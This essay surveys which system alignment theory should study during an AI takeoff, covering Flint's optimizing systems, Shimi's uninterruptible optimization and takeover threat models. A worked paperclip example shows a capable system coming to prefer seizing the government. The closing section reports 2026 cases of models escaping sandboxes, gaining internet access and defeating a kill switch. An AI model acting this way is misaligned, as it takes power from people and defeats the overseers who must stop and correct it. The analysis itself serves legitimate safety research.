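# What system should alignment theory study during an AI takeoff?

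## What the question asks and why a takeoff makes it hard

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as the people it answers to intend. In experimental research on alignment, people train a model, watch what it does and change the training. Theoretical research aims at general claims about how AI systems will behave, including systems that nobody has built yet. Chemists roughly agree that they study molecules, and economists that they study markets, but alignment theorists have no such agreement about what they study. *AI Risk Intro 2*, a primer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the field as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its members have not reached a consensus on its subject matter or how to approach it.

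The question appears explicitly in *What's in your list of unsolved problems in AI alignment*, a thread that the researcher jacquesthibs opened on the forum LessWrong on 7 March 2023. One commenter asks for the correct "object of study" for people who want to understand "the mechanics of a world immediately before and during takeoff". The commenter offers no solution but considers Alex Flint's work and "Shimi's UAO" a good step towards one. Flint treats optimization as something that physical systems do. UAO, short for unbounded atomic optimization, is Adam Shimi's term for pressure on the world that has no known limit and that nobody can in practice interrupt.

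The same answer also raises the question of what form the right alignment goal would take. It might be a utility function over a region of space (a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better) or a set of conditions to satisfy. Writing down a utility function over a region requires picking the region first, so at least part of the question about goals can't be answered until the question about objects is.

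### Where the boundary goes

A theory's object of study is the system it makes claims about. Specifying that object means deciding where the system's boundary lies, which states the system can be in, and which property of it people want to secure. The choice of boundary determines what counts as a failure.

Suppose a shop that sells boiler parts is run almost entirely by AI. One agent (a language model that can act through other software) sets the prices and is told to protect the profit margin. Another orders stock and is told not to hold what doesn't sell. One autumn the stock agent drops some slow-moving lines. The pricing agent detects that stock is scarce and raises the price of what is left, so sales fall and the stock agent drops more lines. By March the shop sells only eleven items, all of them expensive, although the owner wanted a place where people could get their heating fixed.

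If we draw the boundary around the pricing agent alone, nothing has gone wrong, because it followed its instructions, as the stock agent did. If we draw it around both agents, there is an obvious failure in the loop between them. If we also include the owner, we find a second fault. The agents write the monthly report, so the only person who could have broken the loop was the last to hear of it.

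In a second version of the story, the owner wanted high prices all along, and three rival shops run the same software for owners who want the same. Every AI system in town does what the person it answers to intends, so all of them are aligned in the sense given above, yet people still go without heating. *Alignment is not all you need* makes the general point that someone who sorts the dangers of AI into mistakes, misuse and misalignment can overlook large problems that would remain even if alignment were perfectly solved.

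A wider boundary doesn't always reveal more failures, either. If the pricing agent attempts an illegal refund and the payment software rejects it, the shop hasn't failed even though the agent has.

Mathematics may not settle where the boundary belongs. A second answer in *What's in your list of unsolved problems in AI alignment* raises two questions about boundaries and modularity (the way a system divides into parts that keep mostly to themselves). The first is what the right mathematical language for them is, and the second is whether complex systems have such boundaries by default or only after training or selection. One reply calls the first question ill-posed, because boundaries can be described in quantum mechanics, the theory of random dynamical systems and the formalism of neural networks. Another cites Dalton Sakthivadivel's work for the claim that boundaries, in the sense of sparse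 connections between parts, are ubiquitous in high-dimensional systems. If all of that is right, a theorist can find as many boundaries as she likes but still needs a reason to care about one more than the rest.

### Kinds of takeoff

A takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities grow much faster than before, whether over days or years. People have long argued about takeoffs and have often misunderstood each other. Barnett (2020) collected about a dozen meanings of the term in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*.

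Several definitions of takeoff concern speed. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to get from a system of roughly human-level intelligence to one vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the current rate, so even a "slow" takeoff by this definition would not feel slow to people living through it.

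*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", because the old terms confuse the shape of the progress curve with its timing. In a smooth takeoff, developers use AI to develop AI throughout, which may make the takeoff end sooner. A sharp takeoff tends to mean that nobody seriously did this until late.

Other definitions concern how many systems take off. In the scenario known as "foom", which Eliezer Yudkowsky defended, one system quickly outstrips the world's ability to control it. He proposed that this would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which the system gets better at improving itself. Robin Hanson denies that any one project, or even a small set of them, will pull so far ahead of everyone else, but he argues that output could come to double within months. Eric Drexler expects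 many separate AI services. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that he treats self-improvement as a matter of degree, ranging from the entire world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself.

A comment under Barnett's list distinguishes a collective takeoff, in which several systems speed up together without competing, at least in the short term, from a multipolar takeoff, in which they are rivals. The commenter worries most about the multipolar case. A system that won quickly would have goals suited to winning, and there would be no reason for those to be humanity's goals. A stalemate would draw resources into the contest until little remained for people. This argument from selection has no data behind it, but it draws attention to what the competition rewards, which nobody could find by inspecting a single competitor.

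These definitions already imply an object of study. Bostrom times changes in an AI system, while Christiano times changes in the world economy. Someone who expects foom has good reason to study how one mind works, and someone who shares Hanson's expectations has good reason to study something more like a market. On the view Barnett labels "no takeoff", growth never reaches such rates. If that is correct, much of the difficulty in choosing an object goes away, because researchers can study the systems they have and revise as they go.

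### Why speed makes the choice harder

Suppose a thorough safety evaluation takes three months. If a developer replaces its model once a year, the results describe the model in use for the remaining nine months. But if the developer replaces it every two months, an equally good evaluation describes a model that is no longer in use when the results arrive.

Results about one model sometimes transfer to the next because the models are similar. But further training can change how reliable a model's explanations are, as well as what the model can do. In a list of open problems that jacquesthibs copied into the LessWrong thread, Quintin Pope asks how developers who train a language model to write good programs can make sure it keeps describing those programs well in English. If its descriptions get worse, a safety check that consists of reading them will still produce results, but those results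 will be less informative.

Pope also supposes that AI systems do AI research and make twenty advances on the scale of the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 finding about how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data. Pope asks whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers tune a model on people's ratings of its answers, would still work on the resulting systems. Pope leaves the question open, and it is hard for any theory about a present-day model to answer, because by then the model will have helped build its replacement and its defects may have entered the design. A proof about the first system doesn't apply to its twentieth successor unless it also covers the steps in between.

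Alignment theory needs an object of study, even if looking for a fixed one is a mistake. *Why Solving Alignment Is Likely a Category Mistake* objects to treating an AI system and its target as fixed, and compares the hope of solving alignment with the hope for a single paper that delivers geopolitical stability or permanent marital bliss. The comparison is a fair criticism of any guarantee that someone proves once and never revisits. But researchers who expect to keep working on alignment still have to know which system they are working on, just as a diplomat who expects to manage a rivalry for forty years has to know which states are in it.

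### Five tests for a candidate

There is no standard procedure for choosing what to study. The five tests here are this report's own, and no author named so far proposes them as a set.

1. Cause: does the object contain the cause of the harm?
2. Identity: does it stay identifiable as capabilities grow?
3. Measurement: can researchers define it and measure it?
4. Intervention: does it offer a place to step in?
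5. Carry-over: do results about it hold for larger systems?

In the boiler shop example, the pricing agent is a candidate that fails on cause. A theorist could prove many things about the agent without finding the loop that emptied the shelves. Failing on cause is a more serious problem for a candidate than being awkward to measure.

Identity and carry-over are easy to confuse, but a change of mind by the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen helps to distinguish them. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, he recalls that he once believed language models by themselves are "just simulators" and therefore unlikely to become misaligned agents. He thought developers could build superhuman helpers from them if they added only a little fine-tuning (further training for a particular use).

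Gillen still thinks this was about right for the language models he had in mind, which didn't seem to contain goals that could be misaligned. He now thinks his error was to forget what he wanted the helpers for. A system that is useful at a superhuman level has to get past obstacles it has never met, and he argues that it can do so only if it is goal-directed, meaning that it picks its actions because of where they lead. In terms of the tests, the object stayed identifiable, since people could have gone on pointing at a language model throughout, but the safety claim about it did not carry over. Gillen supports his premise with an argument but no experiment, so a reader may well doubt it. Whether or not the premise is true, he had applied a claim about systems at one level of capability to systems at another.

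Measurement is a problem for the whole family of ideas that the LessWrong answer recommends. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, acknowledges that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and that people tend to feel they know one when they see it. Even a good definition might not let anyone determine in practice whether a given system is optimizing, so the group is also looking for effective methods of detection.

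As for intervention, developers control only a few parts of a large model's training. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes this training as an industrial process that runs simple update rules for millions of steps over billions of parameters. The parts developers control include the optimiser, the batch size, the architecture, and the order and mix of the data. An object of study gets some credit if it connects to one of these, or to a law or an off switch. This test deserves some suspicion, though, because the original question was about understanding the world around a takeoff, and an explanation can be correct for years before anyone sees how to use it.

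The tests also conflict, so every candidate will probably fail at least one of the five. For example, widening the boundary makes it more likely that the cause is inside, but also makes what is inside harder to measure.

### The candidates

The widest candidate is Flint's. *The ground of optimization* studies a physically closed system that contains both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on. Shimi's UAO is any optimization pressure that has no known limit and that nobody can stop partway, whatever does the optimizing. A unilateral agent is a single goal-directed system whose own choices settle the outcome without the agreement of others. Dovetail singles agents out because, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, they are "trying" to bring a change about. A world model only predicts. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes this kind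 of prediction in the brain, which comes to represent the fact that tigers pounce because this helps it predict what it will sense next. With a language model, theory could study either the network or the persona, which is the character that the network produces and the user meets. Another candidate is the process by which one AI system helps to design, train or select the next. The last candidate is the collective of AI systems together with the institutions around them. It raises the problem of composition, which is whether a property that holds of each part also holds of the whole.

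## The whole physical system that moves towards a target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as a piece of the world that tends to move towards a small set of states from anywhere in a larger set, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The small set is the target set and the larger one is the basin of attraction. Most systems that fit this definition have nothing to do with AI.

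Flint imagines builders living in a sealed chamber with food, lighting, timber and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it in the morning. The optimizing system is the whole chamber, and the target set is every arrangement of its contents in which a house matches the blueprint. After a disturbance that kills all the builders, the chamber no longer tends towards a house, and in Flint's terms the system has died. He similarly describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth passing beyond the edge of its basin.

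The definition doesn't require any part of the system to want the result, so it is useful for cases like the boiler shop. If the owner put forty product lines back on the shelves by hand, the loop between the two agents would reduce the shop to eleven items again. The shop as a whole has a target set that isn't in either agent's instructions.

### The square root of two

Flint's simplest case is a program that finds the square root of two. It looks for the lowest point of f(x) = (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. It does this by gradient descent, which means that it works out the slope at its current guess and moves the guess a little way downhill. The slope is 4x(x² − 2), so with a step size of 0.05 the rule is:

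new guess = x − 0.2x(x² − 2)

The program starts with a guess of 1, moves to 1.2, 1.334 and 1.393, and continues towards 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 1.8 while the program is running, the next two guesses are 1.354 and 1.399, and the program still approaches 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a variable they depend on.

If the intruder writes in 3 instead, the slope is so steep that the next guess is −1.2. The program then goes to −1.334 and −1.393, and settles on −√2. Flint's essay overstates the basin by treating every number the computer can store as a possible starting point and √2 as the only target. With this step size, every guess between 0 and √7 (about 2.65) leads to √2. A guess of 3 doesn't, but 3.4 does, by way of −3.10 and 1.62. Beyond √12 (about 3.46) the guesses grow without limit. Even a system with a single moving number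 can have a basin with gaps, which someone who tried only guesses between 0 and 2 would miss.

Flint insists that the system here is the physical computer, including the memory that holds the code, and that studying the guess alone would be a mistake. He argues that an analyst who studies only the thing being improved leaves the cause of the improvement out of the system.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

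Robustness, one of three measures Flint uses to compare optimizing systems, is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom even if someone moves or pushes it, but not if someone turns it into a cube. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier built across the slope, which gravity can't do. But it also makes the system fragile in new ways, because a single wrong bit in the robot's memory might stop it.

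In Flint's account, a billiard table is not an optimizing system because it has no robustness. If someone nudges one ball while the others are moving, the balls all come to rest in a different arrangement, and there is no small set of arrangements they return to.

Duality is the extent to which we can tell the engine of the optimization from its object. This is easy with the robot and the ball, but seems impossible with a tree. A tree grows towards its full size even after someone cuts off a branch, and it may grow a new trunk after someone fells it. Natural selection produced the seed but doesn't drive this particular tree's growth, so it isn't the engine. DNA is a better guess, but it does nothing without the rest of the cell, and damage to the DNA in a few cells leaves the tree growing as before. Flint concludes that we shouldn't expect to be able to say which part is the optimizer, any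 more than we can say whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. He took this distrust of a hard line between agent and world from earlier work on embedded agency.

Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give a system a new target. If someone flips one sign in the robot's code, the robot will work to put the ball at the top of the valley. No such change can redirect a ball without a robot, and redirecting a tree would require editing the genes in all of its cells at once. This may be the most important of the three measures for alignment, because if developers can correct a system with a small change, an error or an intruder could also corrupt it with one.

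Flint's class of optimizing systems is narrower than the AI services that Eric Drexler describes, since it excludes a program that recognizes faces in one pass, but broader than goal-directed agents. Flint's example of an optimizing system that isn't a goal-directed agent is the tree, so one critic asks for an AI system that fits the same description. The boiler shop's two agents, taken as a pair, may be such a system.

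### Counting in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed a way to put a number on optimization in *Measuring Optimization Power*. His measure starts from a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. It then takes the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one that came about:

optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

The result is in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, someone achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is a quarter and the power is 2 bits. If only one of a lock's 1,024 combinations opens it, opening the lock takes 10 bits.

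Yudkowsky's measure depends only on the outcome, while Flint's definition also depends on what would have happened after a disturbance. A burglar who opens the lock on the first try by luck scores 10 bits, the same as one who knows how to pick it. If someone spun the dial back halfway through, only the second burglar would reliably get in. Flint's definition seems more useful for an AI system that people may have to stop or correct.

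A count in bits also needs a set of outcomes to count over. *How to measure optimisation power* considers a one-in-a-million solution, worth 19.9 bits, and asks what a million random tries would be. Flint's definition has the same problem, because "small" only has meaning relative to something.

### Objections

One objection is that adding dummy dimensions to a system makes it look like a stronger optimizer. Suppose a system has 1,024 states, one of which is its target, and someone attaches ten switches that do nothing except turn themselves off. The system now has 1,048,576 states and still only one target, so its basin is about a thousand times larger and Yudkowsky's measure rises from 10 bits to 20, although the system achieves nothing more that anyone cares about. The commenter who raised this objection suggests using the simplest description of the states, but admits that observers with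 different ideas of simplicity might still disagree. If so, the strength of an optimizing system depends partly on who is describing it.

Some critics argue that everything is an optimizer, since entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, tends to rise in closed systems from almost any start. Flint replies that disordered states make up nearly all the possible states of the universe, so the target set is hardly smaller than the basin, and the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizer. This reply works less well for a hot metal bar whose temperature evens out, because if we describe the bar by its temperature at each point, even patterns are a tiny share of all possible patterns.

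The other argument is that nothing is an optimizer. Entropy doesn't fall in a closed system, so if we count every arrangement of atoms, there can't be fewer states at the end than at the start. By this measure, even a mushroom growing in a sealed box of soil isn't optimization, though it looks like a clear case. The natural answer is to count coarser states, such as the position of a ball, and ignore the air molecules it has warmed by friction. That seems right to me only in that physicists do the same all the time, and the analyst still has to choose which details to ignore.

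Flint's satellite example shows that the analyst also chooses the boundary. He doesn't count a satellite in orbit as an optimizing system, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and it never returns to the old one. A commenter replies that drag will eventually bring it down, so its target is to be scrap on the ground. Many satellites also carry thrusters that hold them in a chosen orbit. If that orbit is the target, the thrusters are part of the optimizing system and drag is the disturbance, but their roles are reversed if the target is scrap on the ground. The definition gives no reason to prefer either description.

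Other critics point to cases that the definition leaves out. A program can find the lowest point of a function by algebra, in one pass, without keeping an intermediate guess that someone could overwrite. This looks like optimization, but nothing moves towards a target. To include such cases, another commenter proposes that a program solves a task if adding it to an environment turns the environment into an optimizing system for that task. A one-pass solver used by an engineer could then qualify, because the engineer will run it again when something changes. The proposal helps less if a single answer causes all the damage, since nobody can disturb the process halfway.

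Some goals also have no target state. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster whatever speed they have reached. Several critics would therefore replace the target set with a utility function and ask whether its value tends to rise. Flint worries that every system would then count as an optimizing system, because we can invent a function that increases under any behaviour. One critic replies that a rock in a box fits only a function that gives every state the same value, because nothing further happens if someone takes the rock out. Flint accepts the point and says it moves him towards using an ordering of states, provided someone finds a way to measure how tightly the ordering constrains the system.

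The most serious complaint may be that the definition covers too much, since it groups pandemics and runaway global warming with dangerous AI, although they call for very different remedies. The critic thinks the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Flint accepts that a black hole in the middle of a galaxy meets his definition, and that the definition is not yet a good account of agency.

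### Later formal work

Dovetail has tried to do without target sets. *Order-theoretic optimization* uses one ordering for a system's states and another for moments in time. A system is optimizing if it moves up the first ordering as time passes. This definition covers the traveller who always wants to go faster, because the ordering doesn't need a final target. But showing which of two systems is optimizing more strongly requires more than an ordering, such as a probability for each state. Dovetail's *Optimization* measures optimization in bits and defines optimization power as optimization per unit of time, which differs from Yudkowsky's use of the term.

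Flint's worry about invented functions also applies to orderings. Someone can watch what a system does, choose an ordering that ranks that outcome highest, and call the system a strong optimizer. *draft introduction to optimization* raises this problem and treats it as solved. Yet *My research agenda in agent foundations* still asks whether there is a satisfactory formal definition, and how to measure objectively what a system is optimizing for.

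*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* tests Flint's measures in a world simple enough for exact definitions. The Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells, each live or dead, and a fixed rule determines every cell's next state from its neighbours. The study represents an agent as a finite pattern p of live cells and its environment as a context c, which is another pattern with room for p. It then defines robustness as follows:

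p is robust for a property P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the board that starts with p placed in c eventually reaches a state in P.

The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this holds. For example, a pattern called an eater destroys certain small travelling patterns, called gliders, that run into it. If the contexts contain only such gliders, the board always reaches a state in which the eater is alone. The disturbances are part of the starting board, so nobody has to intervene from outside the system.

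The study calls a pattern retargetable for a set of goals if, within some set of contexts, a small change to the pattern can make it robust for any one of them. For example, rotating a glider gun, which fires a stream of gliders, can send them into any quarter of the board. Similarly, changing the input to a pattern that works as a computer can change its output. But a context that overwrites the input will also change the output, so the feature that makes the pattern retargetable also makes it less robust. The study leaves open how general this conflict is. If it is general, developers who want to be able to redirect an AI system may have to accept that accidents can redirect it too.

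The exact definitions still leave "small" undefined. Possible measures of a change's size include the number of cells that differ and the complexity of the change. One example also had to be withdrawn. The empty board had been counted as an optimizing system because a few stray cells on it die out, but by this standard every finite pattern would qualify.

### Alignment as a change to equilibrium behaviour

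In a later essay, Flint compares AI alignment with the alignment of economies, courts, companies and a person's own habits, using "alignment" in a wider sense than the rest of this report. For him, aligning an intelligent system means steering the future towards what we truly value by influencing whatever fixes the system's equilibrium behaviour, which is the behaviour it returns to after small disturbances. One extra barrel of oil makes little lasting difference to a market because the market adjusts, but a new trade rule changes the equilibrium it adjusts towards. In the square-root program, overwriting the guess is like adding the barrel of oil. Changing the 2 in the formula to a 3 is like changing the trade rule, and the guess will move from 1.414 and settle at about 1.732.

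Flint's main example is property rights. Suppose a lawgiver wants to maximize the sum of everyone's utility. She models the society as households and firms that buy whatever suits them best, uses microeconomics to predict how they will behave under different rules, and then sets up a government that enforces property rights. She relies on rules because she can't give every household her goal, and even if she could, the households would still have to work out how to coordinate. If her theory is right, the society moves towards her goal even though each household and firm pursues its own interests.

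The plan can fail in two ways that also worry people who work on AI. The richest firms may go into politics and change the rules, which she had no reason to expect because she modelled them as buyers and sellers. Her goal, the utility of people alive today, may also be incomplete because it leaves out people who come later. An ordinary society changes at roughly the speed of the people who govern it, so she has time to notice the problem and amend the law. Flint fears that some AI systems will develop too fast for people to notice what is wrong with a goal and restate it.

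Flint thinks speed is only part of the difference. An economist can design a regulation without a theory of what an agent is, but Flint argues that people who build an AI system from basic parts need a precise one. A commenter objects that some of his examples, such as teaching a new company to work in quick cycles, would help the company reach almost any goal. Flint agrees that there is a spectrum between making a system more capable and aligning it.

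The physical-system view does fairly well on the test of intervention, because it leads developers to look for whatever sets the target and spend less effort correcting the current state. But it assumes there is an equilibrium to influence, and during a takeoff any equilibrium may not last long.

### When growth changes the target

Flint's definition requires a system to keep moving towards the same target set. On a strict reading, if growth changes the target, the old optimizing system has ended and a new one is running on the same hardware. The definition therefore does badly on the test of identity if a takeoff changes what AI systems tend towards.

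Growth doesn't have to do this. The robot in the valley made the system more robust without changing its target. Flint suggests a similar criterion in the discussion of his essay. When an AI system is added to a person who is trying to get something done, the AI is aligned in this sense if the target set stays the same and the two together reach it faster or more reliably than the person would alone. Developers could in principle repeat the comparison with every new model. But an attempt to switch the AI off is also a disturbance, and a system that has become better at absorbing disturbances may absorb that one too. Growth therefore makes a slightly wrong target harder to correct.

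It may also be hard to tell whether the target has changed. As long as the guess stays between 0 and 2.65, "it finds √2" and "it finds some number whose square is 2" describe the square-root program equally well. If someone changes the guess to 3 and the program settles on −√2, only the second description still fits, although the program hasn't changed. The same problem arises more generally in the Game of Life study, where a pattern can be robust for many properties within the same contexts, and each property is a possible account of its goal. A more capable AI system will meet situations that nobody has tested, and what looks like a new target may be the first evidence of the one it had all along. In that case, the developers should doubt their earlier tests as well as their latest round of training.

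A theorist could respond by widening the boundary to include the developers, the training and all the models they produce. A change in one model's target is then a change of state inside a larger system, which remains the same system. But a claim about a basin of attraction covers many starting points. Researchers can run the square-root program from a thousand different guesses, whereas they will see a takeoff from only one starting point, so any claim about the larger system's basin would have to rest on modelling that system.

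## Optimization that is unbounded and cannot be interrupted

Flint asked how aligning an AI system differs from aligning a society through its laws or a company through its incentives. Adam Shimi gives an answer in *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022), an essay he wrote while working at the AI safety company Conjecture. Laws and incentives can change the world a great deal, but they do it gradually, so people can change course, much as cathedral builders had decades to notice and repair cracks. Shimi worries that unbounded atomic optimization (UAO) by AI would leave no time for such corrections. He offers UAO as a description of the alignment problem that doesn't depend on how AI systems are built or how many there are.

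### Optimization, unbounded and atomic

Shimi, adapting an idea from Flint, uses "optimization" to mean physically pushing the world into a given set of states, as distinct from the search inside a program. A chess program that examines a million positions and prints one move has searched a lot but barely changed the physical world.

Shimi lists five factors that can raise the amount of optimization a task needs, and heating a room illustrates them all. Reaching exactly 20 degrees takes more optimization than reaching anywhere between 18 and 22, because the target set is smaller. Starting from freezing takes more because the room is farther from the target. Making success nearly certain also takes more, as does keeping the room warm all winter while people open the windows. The task may also get harder if the room is described in finer detail, with a separate temperature for each corner.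 Shimi admits that the "amount" is underdefined, and he offers no unit for it. A theorist can therefore rank two tasks that differ in one respect, but can't say whether holding a precise temperature for an hour takes more optimization than holding a rough one for a year.

Shimi's "unbounded" optimization is finite, but nobody knows where its limit is. Human power has more obvious limits. Even absolute monarchs died, and none kept their will in force for thousands of years. People can also manipulate one another only up to a point. If an AI system's power to persuade has no known limit, nobody can guarantee that any particular belief would withstand it. An engineer designing a buttress has to know roughly how much force it must bear, and nobody knows the equivalent for a safeguard against unbounded optimization. Because the definition describes what people don't know about a system, and the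 unknown limit could turn out to be low, it supports only the claim that a safeguard may fail.

"Atomic" comes from distributed computing, where several programs share data. If a bank transfer is an atomic operation, another program can read the accounts before or after the transfer, but never after the money has left one account but before it has reached the other. Shimi uses the word for optimization that people can't interrupt in practice. Stopping it may be physically possible, but only with enormous resources or by solving a hard problem such as getting rivals to agree.

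One commenter on the Conjecture essay found the concept useful but the word "atomic" unhelpful, because people ask what it means and the answer is "uninterruptible". The commenter seems to be right about the word. A footnote explains that Shimi means "indivisible" and not "small", but this clears up a different confusion. The computing term also concerns what other programs can observe, whereas Shimi cares about what people can stop, and people can watch a flood for days without being able to stop it. The word also suggests a yes-or-no property, although his definition depends on how much effort or sacrifice stopping would take.

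### Three ways to lose the chance to stop

Shimi gives no formula, but his three reasons for expecting AI to become uninterruptible fit a simple inequality. People can interrupt a process if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop it < time until the damage is permanent

Computers already do many things much faster than people, so firms have a reason to hand them more of the work. Once a firm has automated a process, the person who checks it becomes the slowest part, and the firm may drop the check if the system seems to be working well.

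Developers take longer to notice problems in a model they don't understand. Understanding even half of what a model does is extremely difficult and expensive, but a developer can get impressive results without understanding any of it. Competition pushes developers to spend money on results rather than on understanding.

Failure to coordinate lengthens the time to decide. If stopping requires a whole economy to give up some kind of model, each company or country does best when the others stop and it continues. Competition is part of all three reasons, so they aren't independent. Developers who could make binding agreements could also keep their human checks and spend more time understanding their models.

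A sudden takeoff and a slow one can both violate the inequality. Suppose a system needs six hours to copy itself beyond anyone's reach. Its developer notices within an hour, but takes a day to assemble the people who can authorize a shutdown. In a slow economic takeoff, the damage might take ten years to become permanent, but people may need two years to see the problem and twelve more to agree on a remedy. Shimi thinks foom is an example of the sudden case. He reads scenarios by Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Andrew Critch as examples of the slow one, and Critch attributes the pressure to the economy itself.

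The owner of the boiler shop could switch off both her agents and price the stock by hand. But if every supplier, bank and rival in the country ran on similar agents, she might be unable to get an order filled without hers. She and everyone else would leave their agents on, even if they all disliked the result.

### How a modest request goes wrong

UAO alone doesn't produce a catastrophe. In most risk stories, the optimization also targets a bad proxy for what people want. Shimi's first kind of proxy sounds harmless because its goal is ordinary. It is loose, meaning that its target set includes many states that nobody wants. It also requires a high probability of success, and the success must last.

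His example is a request to produce 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, about twice the output he assumes for today. This can be done without conquering anything, but a system that keeps improving its chances of success will run out of ordinary ways to do so and will start to prefer states of the world in which nothing can interfere with paperclip production. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration, and the last column assumes that the years are independent.

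| Plan | Chance of success in one year | Chance of ten successful years in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Order more from existing factories | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Buy the steel mills and power stations that supply them | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Take control of the government and the economy | 0.9999 | 0.999 |

If the request requires a 90 per cent chance for one year, all three plans qualify. At 95 per cent the first plan no longer qualifies, and at 99.9 per cent only the takeover qualifies. If the request requires ten good years, the ordinary plan is ruled out even if a 50 per cent chance is enough.

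*Chaining the evil genie*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this kind of argument. It describes a machine with a paperclip factory and the goal of making exactly one paperclip. The machine gains nothing from further paperclips, so it will behave safely as long as the normal way of making one is easier than subjugating humanity.

Either argument can be right, depending on how much effort counts against a plan. Suppose the system scores each plan by its chance of success in one year minus a penalty for effort, and the penalties for the three plans are 0, 0.02 and 0.2. The scores are then 0.90, 0.97 and about 0.80, so buying the steel mills scores highest and the takeover lowest. If the system becomes so capable that the penalties fall to a hundredth of those values, the scores are 0.90, 0.9898 and 0.9979, and the takeover scores highest even though the request is the same.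 A developer who tested the weaker system would have seen it buy steel mills and might have concluded that the goal was safe.

The table assumes that a takeover attempt would almost always succeed. For a weak system, the true success rate is probably close to zero, and a failed attempt would get the system switched off. Nobody has evidence of how capable a system would have to be before that rate started to rise.

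Developers can change each property of the proxy. They can define the target more tightly, so that a conquered country doesn't count as success, or require less certainty or a shorter period. But requiring less certainty only makes the ordinary plan acceptable. The takeover still meets a 90 per cent requirement, so something else, such as a penalty for effort or side effects, has to make the ordinary plan preferable.

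Shimi's second kind of proxy is a utility function that the system maximizes. His best guess is that this ends badly under two conditions:

1. The states people had in mind when they wrote the function score far below the maximum.
2. There is some reachable score at or above which every state is terrible.

Someone who asks for as much money as possible is picturing a comfortable life, but the maximum might involve turning the universe into computers that store one enormous number. The second condition, that every state above the threshold is terrible, already implies that the states people wanted lie below the threshold, since those states are not terrible. The first condition adds only that they lie far below the maximum.

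Shimi concludes that UAO will push the world into the terrible region. That follows only if the optimization is strong enough to reach the threshold, and "no known limit" doesn't guarantee that it is. Some functions also fail the first condition. For example, if a thermostat's score is highest at 20 degrees and its owner wants 20 degrees, the maximum itself is not a danger to her. But the paperclip table applies again if the system maximizes its chance of keeping the room at 20 degrees.

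### A description that covers every story

Shimi claims that arguments based on UAO are at least as probable as any single story about AI risk. This follows from probability theory for any story that involves UAO. If someone gives 5 per cent to a sudden takeover by one system, 4 per cent to a slow loss of control over an automated economy and 3 per cent to a third story, and thinks that all three involve UAO and at most one can happen, she must give UAO at least 12 per cent. If she later decides that sudden takeovers are absurd, that minimum falls to 7 per cent. Shimi reports that people who can't imagine foom often accept the risk when he describes a more structural version of it.

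A 40 per cent chance of UAO does not imply a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, because by Shimi's account UAO does its damage together with a bad proxy. UAO also doesn't cover harms that are limited and soon over, such as an AI system blacking out one city for one night.

The same breadth makes UAO a poor guide to remedies, because the cases it covers need different ones. An automatic cut-off might stop a system that acts within hours, but it would do nothing about an economy that nobody dares to switch off. A treaty might help with the economy but come far too late to stop the system. Shimi compares this with programming, where a more general data type allows fewer operations. UAO does well on the test of identity, since replacing neural networks with another technology would leave the object unchanged. It does badly on the test of intervention until someone specifies which mechanism is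 at work.

### Whether there will be time to correct

Shimi concedes that his description assumes the problem is hard. Some people expect each generation of AI to be only slightly more powerful than the last, which would leave time to adapt and make the process interruptible again. He doubts this and says it looks more like wishful thinking than an argument. This is his opinion, and someone who expects gradual progress could say the same of his pessimism. Eliezer Yudkowsky is more specific in *AGI Ruin*. He claims that people won't have a hundred years and unlimited retries before the first attempt that has to succeed, though he doesn't claim that any of the difficulties he lists would be impossible to solve under those conditions.

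The two camps disagree mainly about how much time and how many attempts there will be, and the events of 2026 are relevant to both.

OpenAI paused training of its strongest models more than once in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI paused again after another model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During that pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the restart date as 1 October.

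Interruption works in the sense that OpenAI, a leading developer, stopped training, made repairs and started again, as people who expect gradual progress say developers will. But both pauses came after a model had escaped, so OpenAI interrupted the next round of training, not the escapes. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also carried a headline saying that the company's kill switch had failed in the September incident. And being able to stop these models is weak evidence that people could stop more capable ones.

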